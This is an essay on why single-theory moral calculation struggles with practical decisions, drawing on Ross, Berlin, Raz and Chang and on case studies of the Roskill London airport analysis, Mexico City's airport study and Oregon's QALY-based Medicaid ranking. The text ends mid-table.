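# The case against deciding practical moral questions by single-theory calculation

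## What single-theory calculation requires

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. According to utilitarianism, the best-known example, the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Other theories start from rights or duties. Single-theory calculation means deciding by one such theory alone. The decision-maker lists the options, scores or tests each under the theory, and chooses one that scores best or is permissible. Public bodies come close to this when they rank road schemes or medical treatments by a formula.

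Some philosophers hold that single-theory calculation cannot settle many practical moral decisions, especially those that affect several groups at once, where settling one part of the problem changes the others. Defenders of calculation answer that the critics have only found bad calculations. Judging between them requires knowing what a calculation needs, and a small private case can show most of this.

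Dana has promised to spend Saturday morning helping a friend move house. At eight o'clock her neighbour rings to say he no longer has a lift to the hospital scan he has waited three months for. Stakeholders are the people whose interests or rights a decision affects. Here they include Dana, the friend, the neighbour and the tenant who is due to move into the friend's old flat at noon. The tenant counts even though he has never heard of Dana, because a stakeholder need not take part in the decision.

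### What three theories would have Dana do

A utilitarian would have Dana estimate how much better or worse off each option would make each person, and add up the estimates. Suppose that helping with the move is worth +4 to the friend, +2 to the tenant and −5 to the neighbour, a total of +1. Driving the neighbour is worth +6 to him, −3 to the friend and −1 to the tenant, a total of +2, so Dana drives him. Where results are uncertain, she would use expected values, counting each possible result in proportion to its probability. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* presents this version as the natural first reading of such a theory.

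Even this sum requires a lot. Dana has to list every option; if she doesn't think of paying for a taxi, the calculation won't include it. She also has to foresee the effects of each option. And a point for the neighbour has to be worth the same as a point for the friend.

A theory of duties tests an action against duties instead of adding up its effects. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) attributes to Immanuel Kant a version in which duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth allow no exception for looser duties such as relieving distress. On this version, Dana helps with the move because she promised to, however large the neighbour's loss. This is still single-theory calculation, since one test settles the matter.

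The test does have to give a usable answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls a theory action-guiding if it classes each option as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. According to the entry, a theory can fall short by requiring two acts when the agent can do only one, or by having a gap and recommending nothing. If Dana had promised the same morning to two friends, a rule that promises must always be kept would fail in the first way.

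W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher, rejected both approaches. He argued that several basic considerations bear on what we ought to do, and he called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as its being the keeping of a promise, that would make the act our duty if nothing else of moral significance counted against it. His list, for which he claimed no completeness, runs as follows:

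- fidelity: keeping promises and not lying
- reparation: making up for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude: returning services
- justice: preventing distributions of happiness that do not match merit
- beneficence: improving the condition of others
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others, which Ross thought more binding than beneficence

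Dana owes fidelity to her friend and beneficence to her neighbour. If the neighbour looked after her children last winter, she also owes him gratitude. On Ross's view, she should study the situation as fully as she can until she forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one of these duties is more pressing than the others.

Ross's main target was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Both men agreed that one may break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. Moore's reason was that this produces more good, while Ross thought that relieving distress is, in those circumstances, more of a duty. To test the difference, Ross imagined that keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good. On Moore's theory it would then make no difference which one did, but Ross would keep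 the promise without hesitation. The damage that broken promises do to trust, which a utilitarian might raise as an objection, is already included in the totals Ross set equal. Ross held that benevolence overrides a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, so a one-point advantage in Dana's case would hardly be enough.

Ross gives no rule for weighing one duty against another. He accepted this objection but replied that his rivals were no better off. Moore counted several things as good, so someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure "can only fall back on an opinion" about which good is greater. This reply works against Moore but not against a utilitarian who recognises only pleasure as a good. Against that utilitarian, Ross argued that pleasures and their causes are so various that nobody could readily apply the standard.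 This second argument is about what people can know, whereas the first is about whether a scale exists.

### Several values, perhaps no common scale

Ross's position is a form of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. Dana is a pluralist if she thinks that loyalty and health each matter in themselves, and a monist if she thinks that both matter only because they make lives go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, since a pluralist need not hold that all value systems are equally true. It also notes that the division between monists and pluralists does not match the familiar schools. Kant can count as a monist about principles, while a utilitarian who thinks that well-being consists of several distinct goods is a pluralist. A single theory can therefore include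 several basic values. Ross's list is one such theory, but it lacks the weights needed to calculate with it.

A calculation over several values needs some way to trade them off, so it matters whether the values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Dana may have no idea how many hours of her friend's disappointment equal one missed scan and still be sure that the scan matters more. She can then rank the options without being able to add them up. Incomparability is the stronger claim that neither option is better and that they are not equally good; the argument for it appears with the London airport case. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* drew the same distinction, but the current edition uses "incommensurable" for what is called incomparable here. On either usage, pluralism alone does not prove that incomparable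 options exist.

One common argument for pluralism starts from regret. Suppose Dana drives the neighbour, is right to do so, and still feels that she left her friend's claim unmet. If the two options differed only in how much of a single good they contained, it is hard to see what she could regret about choosing the one with more. The argument has some force, but it does not show that the values are incommensurable, because a person who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate can still miss the chocolate.

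Isaiah Berlin popularised the link between plural values and the lack of a common scale in his 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) summarises Berlin's position as the view that liberty, equality, loyalty and justice are all objectively important, that they often conflict, and that no common metric exists for comparing them. Berlin offered no method for choosing between them.

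Charles Larmore extended the case from values to the structure of morality. Larmore (1987), in the *Conclusion* to *Patterns of Moral Complexity*, names three patterns that moral philosophers have tended to simplify away. Rules associated with the virtues require judgement about when and how to apply them. Considerations that rightly override others in politics need not do so in private life. The ultimate sources of moral value are "not one, but many", so morality need not be fundamentally a matter of either duties or consequences. The reviewer for the *Review of Metaphysics*, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity [Book Review]* (1988), took Larmore's target to be the search for a "fully explicit decision making procedure for settling moral questions", which is very nearly single-theory calculation. Larmore says plainly that he does not reject moral theory as such.

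Yaacov, of the University of Haifa, bases his case on how decisions interact, which neither Ross nor Berlin did. He makes it as part of a proposal for moral reasoning by machines. His example is choosing a site for an international airport. The choice affects residents, ecosystems and future generations, and must take account of public health, economic benefit, access and land use at once. Settling one of these issues may "ripple outward", changing the moral weight or feasibility of the others. Yaacov concludes that such links often rule out a solution from any single evaluative perspective.

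### Decisions that change each other

That conclusion doesn't follow just from decisions being interdependent. Decisions are interdependent when the choice in one changes the value, cost or availability of the options in another. In a hypothetical town, the council is deciding whether to close the coal plant and whether to open a bus line to the nearest city. It scores everything relative to doing nothing, which counts as 0.

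| | No bus line | New bus line |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant | 0 | −1 |
| Close the plant | −2 | +5 |

Closing the plant alone cleans the air but leaves its workers with no job they can reach. Adding the bus line alone leaves the town with half-empty buses at public expense. If the town does both, the former plant workers ride to jobs in the city, the buses fill, and the air is clean. An official who compares each proposal separately with doing nothing scores them −2 and −1 and rejects both, so the town misses its best option, which is to adopt them together.

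If the two decisions were independent, the value of doing both would be the sum of their separate values, −3, but it is actually +5. The difference of 8 comes entirely from how the decisions interact, so assessing each proposal separately misses all of it. Part of the difference is a ripple effect, which is an effect on people or choices beyond those the decision-maker set out to address. Here, closing the plant also changes how many people need a bus.

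The official's mistake is not the fault of utilitarianism, since all four figures in the table could come from a single theory. A council that scores the four combinations instead of the two proposals finds the +5. A theory of duties can also assess packages. If the council once promised the plant's workers that they would always have work within reach, closing the plant alone breaks that promise, but closing it and providing the bus line as well keeps it.

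Using a single scale also doesn't require simple addition. Moore, a monist about goodness, allowed for "organic unities", in which the amount of good that one thing contributes depends on what accompanies it. The proposals in the town interact causally, because the bus changes what happens to the workers, while in an organic unity the combination itself affects the value. A single theory can score the whole in both cases. Interdependence therefore shows that proposals shouldn't be scored one at a time, but it doesn't by itself refute single-theory calculation.

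### Five claims that critics run together

A critic of single-theory calculation may be attacking a standard of rightness or a decision procedure. A standard of rightness is what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method that a person, an organisation or a machine uses to choose. A utilitarian can accept the utilitarian standard without using it as a decision procedure, because someone who always tries to maximise good results may get worse results than someone who follows a few sound habits. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that practical objections to the theory fail because critics confuse the two. The laboratory simulations will test this defence.

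Suppose first that clean air and the workers' livelihoods share no scale. Then the figure of +5 measures nothing, and a theory that defines the right act as the one with the highest total faces a problem as a standard, whatever method the council uses. Of the five claims, only this one directly challenges a theory, and it applies to theories that add, not to those that only test. Its force also depends on whether the council can still rank the four combinations. If it can, one is best, though nobody can find it by addition. If some combinations are incomparable, there may be no best one. Even then, a theory could use the economist Amartya Sen's rule of choosing any option that is not worse than another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on incommensurable values. More than one choice may then be justified.

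A critic may object instead that nobody can know the effects. The council cannot tell whether employers in the city will still be hiring in three years. This counts against the procedure, but if closing the plant and opening the line is in fact the best combination, it remains so even if the council doesn't know it. A defender can take only limited comfort from that, because most people expect a moral theory to give some guidance, and one that nobody could follow, even roughly, would lose much of its point.

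The number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no decision. Two decisions give four combinations, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. This too is an objection to a method, and it is weaker than it looks where a computer can search the combinations or most of the decisions do not interact.

It is harder to classify reasonable disagreement as an objection to a theory or to a procedure. A plant worker and the parent of an asthmatic child may both be well informed and fair-minded and still rank the options differently. One of them may be mistaken, so their disagreement alone does not show that no single theory is correct. It does give the council a reason not to impose a ranking that many of the people affected could reasonably refuse, which is an objection to a procedure. But if people disagree because they give priority to different and equally legitimate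 considerations, as Yaacov interprets Larmore, their disagreement is evidence for pluralism. A critic who wants to use it against a theory first has to argue that this is why people disagree.

The last claim concerns organisations. Suppose the town has an energy office and a transport office, each with its own budget and each scoring only its own proposal. The energy office finds −2, the transport office finds −1, and both recommend doing nothing. Each has applied the theory correctly to its own question. The mistake was in how the council divided the question, so changing the theory would not fix it. If both offices instead weighed prima facie duties, as Ross recommends, the energy office would still be considering the plant's closure without a bus for its workers.

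## The third London airport: putting every effect on one money scale

The council's two offices went wrong because neither looked at the whole question. One remedy is to give the question to a single body and have it add up every effect of every option. Britain tried this between 1968 and 1971. Heathrow was filling up, and a rebellion in Parliament had helped stop the government building London's third airport at Stansted in Essex. In May 1968 the Labour government set up a commission under a High Court judge, Eustace Roskill, to ask when London would need a new four-runway airport and where it should go.

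The Roskill Commission compared the sites by cost-benefit analysis. Analysts using this method list the effects of each option on everyone, turn each effect into a sum of money, count later sums for less than earlier ones, and rank the options by total benefit minus total cost. The result resembles the utilitarian sum in Dana's case, with pounds in place of points of welfare. The two methods can rank the options differently, because cost-benefit analysis usually counts a pound the same whoever loses it, while a poor household suffers more from losing it than a rich one does.

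### How Cublington beat Foulness

The commission started with 78 sites and cut them to 29, then to four. Bedfordshire Archives list the four as Foulness on the Essex coast, Nuthampstead in Hertfordshire, Thurleigh in Bedfordshire and Cublington in Buckinghamshire. Foulness had come only 13th on the long list, four places behind Stansted. Needham reports in *Maplin* that it reached the short list because one commissioner, the planner Colin Buchanan, insisted on it.

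According to Boyle (2015), in *Heathrow*, the research team kept 25 calculations separate until the end so that nobody's judgement could influence the total. The team priced aircraft noise, disruption from building work, flight delays and extra traffic, and added the cost of getting passengers and freight to the airport. The total for Foulness was about £100 million higher than for Cublington.

Lord Silkin told the House of Lords in February 1971 that £71 million of this £100 million gap was the extra cost to travellers of reaching Foulness (Hansard, 1971). He put the margin of error at some £50 million and the cost of the whole scheme at £5,400 million. The gap was less than 2 per cent of the total, but most of that total would have been the same at any site, so the percentage proves little. The margin of error matters more, except where an error affects all the sites alike and so cancels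 out.

Silkin wanted to strike out the £71 million because travellers, not the community, would pay it. But travellers' interests count too, including the time they would lose getting to Foulness. Viscount Simon, who chaired both the Port of London Authority and a company promoting Foulness, had a better argument. The commissioners had accepted that people may fly if they are willing to pay for it, including the social costs. Simon argued that by choosing Cublington to save passengers time and money, the commissioners made the people under the flight paths bear those social costs instead. In a human community it matters who gains and who loses, so adding up the gains and losses is not enough.

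More accurate prices would not meet Simon's objection that one group suffers for another group's convenience, because a total does not show who gains and who loses. A defender of the analysis can reply that the winners could compensate the losers. But in 1971, as Silkin pointed out, the law entitled displaced owners only to the market value of their homes and their removal expenses. It gave no compensation to people who stayed and lived with the noise.

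The commissioners had reasons beyond the total. In extracts from their report printed in Action Forum's *Diary of Third London Airport at Foulness* (1971), they forecast that Foulness would handle 12 million fewer passenger journeys than Cublington or Thurleigh in 1991, and 30 million fewer in 2000. They feared it would never earn an adequate return.

Buchanan alone dissented. In Needham's summary, he thought an airport at any inland site would be "an environmental disaster". He also saw a coastal airport as a way to bring work to the poor districts east of London. The research team had said it could not quantify this employment benefit, so the total left it out. Lord Dowding told the Lords he had seen an estimate that would take £100 million off Foulness's disadvantage. If that estimate was roughly right, including the benefit could have closed the entire gap.

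### Luton, and the question of how many runways

The commission considered how each site would affect the existing airport at Luton, whose flight paths overlapped with those of Cublington. An airport at Cublington or Thurleigh would in effect close Luton, while one at Foulness, on the coast, would let Luton grow. The commissioners concluded that even modest growth at Luton would leave more households affected by noise from Foulness and Luton together than by noise from Cublington. Their calculation included this indirect effect, which many people who simply preferred the coast had missed.

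Simon replied that the government could forbid Luton to expand. If so, there were at least three combinations to compare: Cublington with Luton closed, Foulness with Luton growing, and Foulness with Luton held at its current size. An analysis that scored Foulness only with a growing Luton left out the combination Foulness supporters wanted.

Anthony Crosland, the Labour minister who had set up the commission, found a larger omission. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1971), he complained that the commissioners had drawn up their short list before studying when London would need the runways, so they considered only places with room for four. Yet on their own best forecast, no site would have a third runway before 1995 or a fourth before 2002. A search for a one- or two-runway airport could have included other places, with different noise, different roads and a smaller new town. Crosland accepted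 some of the blame, because the terms of reference he had agreed mentioned four runways.

Both complaints concern interdependent decisions, and the remedy for both is more calculation. The analysts could have added Luton's future and the number of runways to the options they scored. But each addition brings in another decision, which is itself linked to regional policy, the railways and the Channel Tunnel. Somebody has to decide where to limit the list of options before the calculation starts.

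### Foulness chosen and abandoned

By the time the full report appeared in January 1971, the Conservatives under Edward Heath had taken office. Heath thought that the environmental pressures of an inland site would be "so outrageous that they must be allowed to outweigh any small financial advantage". His ministers also believed that Parliament would never approve Cublington. Treasury officials held to the commission's verdict and ranked Cublington first, Thurleigh second and Foulness third, but they were overruled. Hansard's *Maplin Development Bill* records that the government announced its choice of Foulness on 26 April 1971. The site soon became better known as Maplin, after the sands where the runways were to be built.

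Peter Self, a professor of planning and the fiercest critic of the Roskill analysis, still saw a use for cost-benefit analysis in cases like this. *Implicit Price Control*, an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, quotes him on what he called implicit prices. A government sets one whenever it gives up resources to achieve or avoid something that nobody buys or sells. On the commission's figures, ministers who chose Foulness put a price of at least £100 million on sparing Cublington. An analyst can then ask whether they would pay as much to spare a similar valley from a motorway. Self thought such comparisons were a good way to expose inconsistency, but he denied that cost-benefit analysis could make the decision, because there is "no authoritative way of defining and evaluating the 'interests' involved".

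The airport at Maplin never opened. In 1973 the Civil Aviation Authority found that larger aircraft and better traffic control would make the existing runways sufficient for longer, and the oil crisis then raised the cost of flying. A government review in 1974 found that London's runways could handle 620,000 flights in 1990, against an expected demand of 565,000. By then Maplin's estimated cost had reached £650 million, more than double that of the next alternative, and Heathrow and Gatwick would have had to expand whether or not Maplin opened. A new Labour government abandoned the project on 18 July 1974.

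The commission had forecast 56.6 million passengers at London's airports in 1980, but about 40 million came. Lower forecasts weakened the case for a large new airport anywhere, so the shortfall does not show that Cublington was the right choice. London eventually got its extra capacity at Stansted, which had not made the short list. Kay (2012), in *London's new airport held to ransom by folly*, describes Stansted as a predictable failure for long-haul flights and says that low-cost airlines saved its expensive terminal from becoming a white elephant.

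### Prices for noise and for homes

Quiet is not sold directly, so the research team tried to infer its value from house prices. If a house under a flight path sells for £500 less than a similar house elsewhere, an analyst can take £500 as the cost of the noise. The inference works only if buyers know about the noise and can afford to live elsewhere. It can also understate the harm of a new airport, because people who hardly mind noise tend to buy the noisy houses, whereas a new runway brings noise to everyone already living under its flight paths.

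The market price of a home also leaves out any value it has to its owner above that price. The commission therefore had researchers ask householders how much money would compensate them for moving away. A significant proportion answered, in effect, that no sum would. Adams (1993), in *The Emperor’s Old Clothes*, quotes the economist David Pearce as saying that the study chose to "truncate the distribution at some arbitrary level", which meant assigning a finite sum to each refusal.

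A hypothetical street of ten households shows how much can depend on that sum. Eight of them would move for £2,000 above the market price, and two refuse at any price. The street's total loss is £26,000 if the analyst enters £5,000 for each refusal, but £116,000 if the analyst enters £50,000. The households' answers give no reason to choose one figure over the other.

The refusals caused trouble because of how the researchers framed the question. An economist can ask what someone would pay to avoid a loss (their willingness to pay) or what they would take as compensation for it (their willingness to accept). By convention, cost-benefit analysts value benefits by willingness to pay and losses by willingness to accept. This follows from the method's moral basis, which is that a project passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Only the losers' willingness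 to accept shows how much compensation that would take.

The two measures can differ enormously, because what people can pay depends on what they have, but what they can demand has no upper limit. Adams borrows an example from the economist E. J. Mishan, in which a smoker and a non-smoker share a railway compartment. If the rules allow smoking, the non-smoker has to buy clean air, and a poor asthmatic can offer only a little. If the rules forbid smoking without the other passenger's consent, the smoker has to buy that consent, and the same asthmatic may refuse every offer. The asthmatic's lungs and the smoke are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from who holds the right.

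An analyst who picks a measure has already taken a view on who is entitled to what. Viscount Simon reminded the Lords that people on the ground had lost in 1920 their common-law right to object to aircraft noise. Analysts following the law would have asked residents what they would pay for quiet. Instead, they asked what residents would accept for their homes, which treated them as having something that others had to buy from them. Analysts could use a theory of rights to decide which question is proper, but they can't use cost-benefit analysis, because they must choose the question before they can begin it.

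Adams goes further, arguing that the method is useless wherever people hold something to be beyond price, because willingness to accept is the only fair measure of a loss and a single infinite answer makes the total unusable. This conclusion is too strong. Adams himself grants that governments may legitimately override passionately held convictions for the public good, so a refusal to name a price cannot have infinite weight in every sound way of deciding. A utilitarian can add that an answer to a questionnaire is only evidence of how much worse off a person would be. Someone who would never sell may still recover from a forced move within a year. This reply defends utilitarianism but gives up the assumption that prices can stand in for welfare, on which the commission's calculation depended.

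### A church against minutes

The Norman church at Stewkley stood in the way of the Cublington runways. Adams says that the commission entered it at its fire-insurance value of £50,000, and he treats this as one of the exercise's two best-remembered absurdities. In Boyle's version, somebody on the team proposed the insurance value (which he gives as £51,000) as a joke, everyone laughed, and the story reached the press. Adams had published criticisms of the commission at the time, while Boyle draws on his own later book, and neither cites the commission's papers on this item. In the published extracts from the report, the commissioners call the loss of the church a harsh sacrifice, even though it "could be moved". They clearly weighed the loss in words, but they may also have entered a figure for it.

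Whoever is right about the church's value, the ranking of the sites would have been the same even if the church had been valued at a thousand times £50,000, because that figure is only one two-thousandth of the gap between the sites. It is harder to say whether any figure would have been correct.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that some pairs of values have no common scale. The argument can be applied to the airport. Suppose only the church and passengers' travel time are at stake. Under Keep, the church stands and passengers travel to the more distant site. Under Save, the church is demolished and each passenger's journey is 20 minutes shorter. A careful judge who knows all the facts finds neither option better.

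The judge might conclude that Keep and Save are equally good. We can test this with a third option, Save-plus, which is the same as Save except that it shortens the journey by 21 minutes, one more than Save does. Save-plus is better than Save, so if Keep and Save were equally good, Save-plus would also be better than Keep. But the judge does not find it better than Keep, because one more minute does not settle whether to demolish a Norman church. So Keep and Save are not equally good, and the judge had already found that neither was better. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable.

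Ruth Chang, an American philosopher, accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". She starts with a version of Save that shortens each journey by one second. Keep is better than this version, so the two are comparable. She then lengthens the saving one second at a time. Chang thinks that such a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, Keep and the 20-minute version of Save are still comparable, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

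The same kind of reasoning leads to trouble with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing the grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The philosopher John Broome argues that the hard cases are vague in a similar way. "Better" has no sharp boundary, and for a range of savings it is neither true nor false that Save is better than Keep. One more minute leaves the pair inside that range, which explains the judge's reaction without a fourth relation.

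Others say that one option is better, or the two are equal, but the judge doesn't know which, and an extra minute is too little to remove the doubt. This fits many real decisions and much of the Roskill evidence, since nobody knew how many people would fly. It fits the church example less well, because the judge there knows every fact about the building, the passengers and their journeys, and the difficulty remains. A defender of this view has to say that there is a further fact, beyond all of these, about which option is better.

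These views have different implications for single-theory calculation. If the judge is merely ignorant, there is a correct exchange rate between churches and minutes, and the analyst only has to estimate it. If the matter is vague, a range of exchange rates is acceptable, and the analyst can trust only a ranking that holds across the whole range. If the options are incomparable or on a par, there may be no best site to find, although Sen's rule of avoiding any option that is worse than another still applies. None of this shows that Cublington and Foulness were such a pair. The argument works only where a choice is close, and someone may think that keeping the church and the quiet was clearly worth £100 million, or clearly not.

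### Six attributes for Mexico City

In 1971 two American decision analysts, Ralph Keeney and Richard de Neufville, worked on a similar choice for Mexico's Ministry of Public Works. The old airport at Texcoco was about five miles from the centre of Mexico City, and the alternative site, Zumpango, was about 25 miles to the north. Their study, described in Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), is probably the best answer to Roskill's critics, because it combines several values in one calculation without relying on a market price for any of them.

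The analysts scored whole plans, each of which assigned every class of aircraft (international, domestic, private and military) to one of the two sites for each of the years 1975, 1985 and 1995. They examined about a hundred of the 4,096 possible plans and described each by six attributes. The weights in the last column come from the officials' judgements.

| Attribute | Worst to best level | Weight (k) |
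|---|---|---|
| Cost, in millions of pesos | 4,000 to 500 | 0.48 |
| Capacity, in aircraft movements per hour | 50 to 130 | 0.60 |
| Average travel time to the airport, in minutes | 90 to 12 | 0.10 |
| People killed or seriously injured per accident | 1,000 to 1 | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 250,000 to 2,500 | 0.18 |
| People exposed to high noise | 1,500,000 to 2,000 | 0.18 |

To set the weight for capacity, the analysts asked officials to imagine choosing between a plan with the best capacity but the worst level of the other five attributes, and a gamble that would give either the best level of all six or the worst level of all six. If the officials were indifferent when the chance of the best result was 60 per cent, capacity had a weight of 0.60. The weights apply only to the ranges in the table. Travel time has a low weight because officials cared much less about the difference between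 12 and 90 minutes than about the other ranges. A wider range of travel times would have raised its weight.

Similar questions about gambles gave each attribute a utility, u, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The next step was to combine the six utilities into one. Keeney had proved that when two conditions both hold, only a simple family of formulas can do this.

- Preferential independence: how much of one attribute the officials would give up for some of another does not depend on the levels of the remaining four.
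- Utility independence: their preferences between gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels at which the other five are fixed.

If both conditions hold, the utility u of a whole plan satisfies

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kk₆u₆).

Here k₁ to k₆ are the weights, u₁ to u₆ are the utilities of the six attributes, and K is a constant that makes a plan with the best level of every attribute score 1. When the weights add up to 1, K is zero and the formula becomes a plain weighted sum, u = k₁u₁ + … + k₆u₆. The Mexican weights add up to 1.89, so K is about −0.88.

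The negative K means that attributes partly substitute for one another. Raising capacity from worst to best adds 0.60 to a plan that is worst on every other attribute. If the plan already has the lowest cost, which is worth 0.48, the same improvement adds only 0.35, for a total of about 0.83. Simply adding the two values would give 1.08, more than a perfect plan can score. Keeney and de Neufville's formula therefore allows the value of one attribute to depend on another, which critics of calculation often assume a formula cannot do.

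It doesn't allow for every kind of dependence. The link between Foulness and Luton would violate neither condition, because it is causal. It changes how many people hear the noise, and an analyst who scores whole plans can enter the right number in the noise column. If the values themselves are interdependent, the plain weighted sum fails first, because it requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Under that condition, the officials don't care whether good levels of two attributes tend to occur together or apart.

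The multiplicative formula fails too when the trade-off between two attributes depends on the level of a third, which violates preferential independence. Travel time in the Mexican study is an average per traveller. Cutting it by ten minutes is worth more money at an airport with 130 movements an hour than at one with 50, because more people save the ten minutes. The trade-off between time and cost therefore depends on capacity. An analyst can often fix this by using a different attribute, such as the total hours that all travellers spend on the journey. The formula also has only one constant K, so the attributes must either all partly replace one another or all reinforce one another. If two of them reinforce each other while two others partly replace each other, the analyst needs a formula with more terms, and the officials have to answer more questions.

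A second, less formal analysis compared the steps that the government could take immediately and included flexibility and political consequences, which the six attributes had left out. The ministry, which had favoured a full move to Zumpango, now recommended developing Zumpango in phases so that later governments could decide how far to go. The government did not build the airport, and the city's flights stayed at Texcoco for decades. In 2022 a second airport, Felipe Ángeles, opened at a former air base in the municipality of Zumpango.

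The study only partly answers Raz. The officials gave exact answers because the method requires them. If one of them had felt that a quieter city and a cheaper airport were on a par, a slightly better gamble would not have changed the official's mind, and the analysts would still have had to settle on a figure. The weights also reflect only the officials' values. The table counts a family facing eviction among up to 250,000 displaced people, at a trade-off the family had no part in setting. The study shows that a group of decision-makers can make its values consistent enough to calculate with, which is a real achievement, but it leaves open whether the decision should rest on those values.

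### Kay's defence of Roskill, and Heathrow

John Kay, a British economist, considers the Roskill report "a model of dispassionate analysis" and thinks Cublington was almost certainly the right answer in 1971. He thinks it was far enough from London to limit the noise and on the right side of the city for most passengers. He also says the commissioners used cost-benefit analysis to organise the evidence rather than to make the decision, and he rejects the usual view that they simply added up the figures.

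The record partly supports him. The commissioners wrote at length about noise, planning and landscape, and presented their choice as a "balanced judgement of advantages and disadvantages". Crosland, who disagreed with them about the runways, told the Commons that nobody who had read the report could accuse them of ignoring everything but the economics. But Dowding and Simon both found that passengers' travel costs alone had put Cublington ahead of Foulness. Boyle adds that some of the planners on the commission had expected Foulness to win and felt cheated by the total. The commissioners may have been free to depart from the total, but only Buchanan did.

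Kay also credits the commission with good foresight, saying that it expected 100 million passengers a year in London by the end of the century and that the actual number was 115 million. The published extracts from the report give a forecast of about 200 million for 2000, though that figure covers the whole airport system the commission considered and may not be comparable. Either way, the forecast for 1980, made less than ten years earlier, was about 40 per cent too high.

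In *The flaws in the case for Heathrow* (2015), Kay criticises the forecasts behind the present plan for a third runway at Heathrow. He objects that they describe air travel over the next 60 years in immense detail, down to the routes that airlines will choose, when jet airliners had only just entered service 60 years before he wrote. His two judgements are consistent if the purpose of an analysis is to set out the evidence, because extra detail about the unknowable adds no evidence.

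After an official commission backed a north-west runway at Heathrow in 2015, the UK Government compared it with two other schemes, one of them at Gatwick. Its *Further Review and Sensitivities Report* puts the Heathrow runway ahead on net social benefit, which is all the gains to society minus all the losses except the developer's construction costs. The analysts left those costs out because private companies would bear them and could decide for themselves whether to build.

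Construction costs have since become central to the dispute. In an October 2025 debate (Hansard, *Heathrow*), one speaker put the cost of expansion at £49 billion and the market value of the whole airport at about £9.5 billion, and doubted whether anyone could finance it. In May 2026 a Liberal Democrat opponent said that the cost had doubled in ten years and that nearly 300,000 extra flights would put the country's climate targets almost out of reach (Hansard, *Heathrow Airport*, 2026). A doubling of the construction cost does not by itself lower a net social benefit that leaves this cost out. It would lower the benefit if the airport raised its charges to cover the cost and some airlines and passengers then flew less or went elsewhere.

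## Oregon's health list: ranking treatments by cost and benefit

In 1990 a commission in Oregon tried to avoid the Roskill team's trouble with prices by measuring the benefits of medical treatments in years of healthy life and only the costs in dollars. The state meant to use the results to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the health insurance that the federal government and the states fund together for poor Americans.

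Oregon's idea of ranking treatments followed the death of Coby Howard in December 1987. Coby, a seven-year-old on Medicaid, needed a bone marrow transplant that the state no longer covered. Perry and Hotze (2011) describe in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* how the case shocked the state. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued against starting with transplants, because thousands of poor Oregonians could not get even basic care.

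The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) put the number of uninsured Oregonians at about 400,000 and projected that the reform, Senate Bill 27, would bring 118,200 of them into Medicaid. To afford this, the state would cover fewer treatments. DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* lists among the original aims meeting budget limits by reducing benefits, without dropping people or paying doctors less than the cost of care. Decisions about how many people to insure and what to cover depend on each other, because money spent on a treatment could have insured somebody else.

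Legislators assigned the job of ranking treatments to an independent Health Services Commission of eleven people, five of them doctors. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund treatments, but it could not change the order.

### Healthy years as the unit of benefit

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health during that year. Full health has a weight of 1 and a state as bad as death has a weight of 0, so ten years at 0.6 count as six QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs a patient can expect with it, minus the number without it.

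Oregon adapted its weights from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. In *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a patient who has a bad cough, spends most of the day in bed and cannot work, but can still wash and dress. Full health scores 1. The cough reduces the score by 0.257, being in bed by 0.077 and being unable to work by 0.061, which leaves 0.605. Spending ten years in full health instead of in that state would gain the patient 3.95 QALYs.

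To find out how Oregonians would set the weights, interviewers telephoned people at random and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated six limitations on daily life and 23 symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Few treatments had good outcome studies, so hundreds of specialists estimated what each treatment did for each condition. The Commission then gave every pair of a condition and its treatment a score:

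score = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Each treatment's score is its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and the treatments with the lowest scores go to the top of the list. Buying the cheapest QALYs first yields the most QALYs from a fixed budget. This is single-theory calculation that maximizes total QALYs, and it is close to utilitarianism with health in place of welfare. The ranking gives the largest total only if the treatments do not affect one another's costs and benefits. Vaccination breaks this condition because it reduces the number of people who later need treatment.

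David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the Commission, published some of the draft figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The last two columns below can be calculated from the others.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
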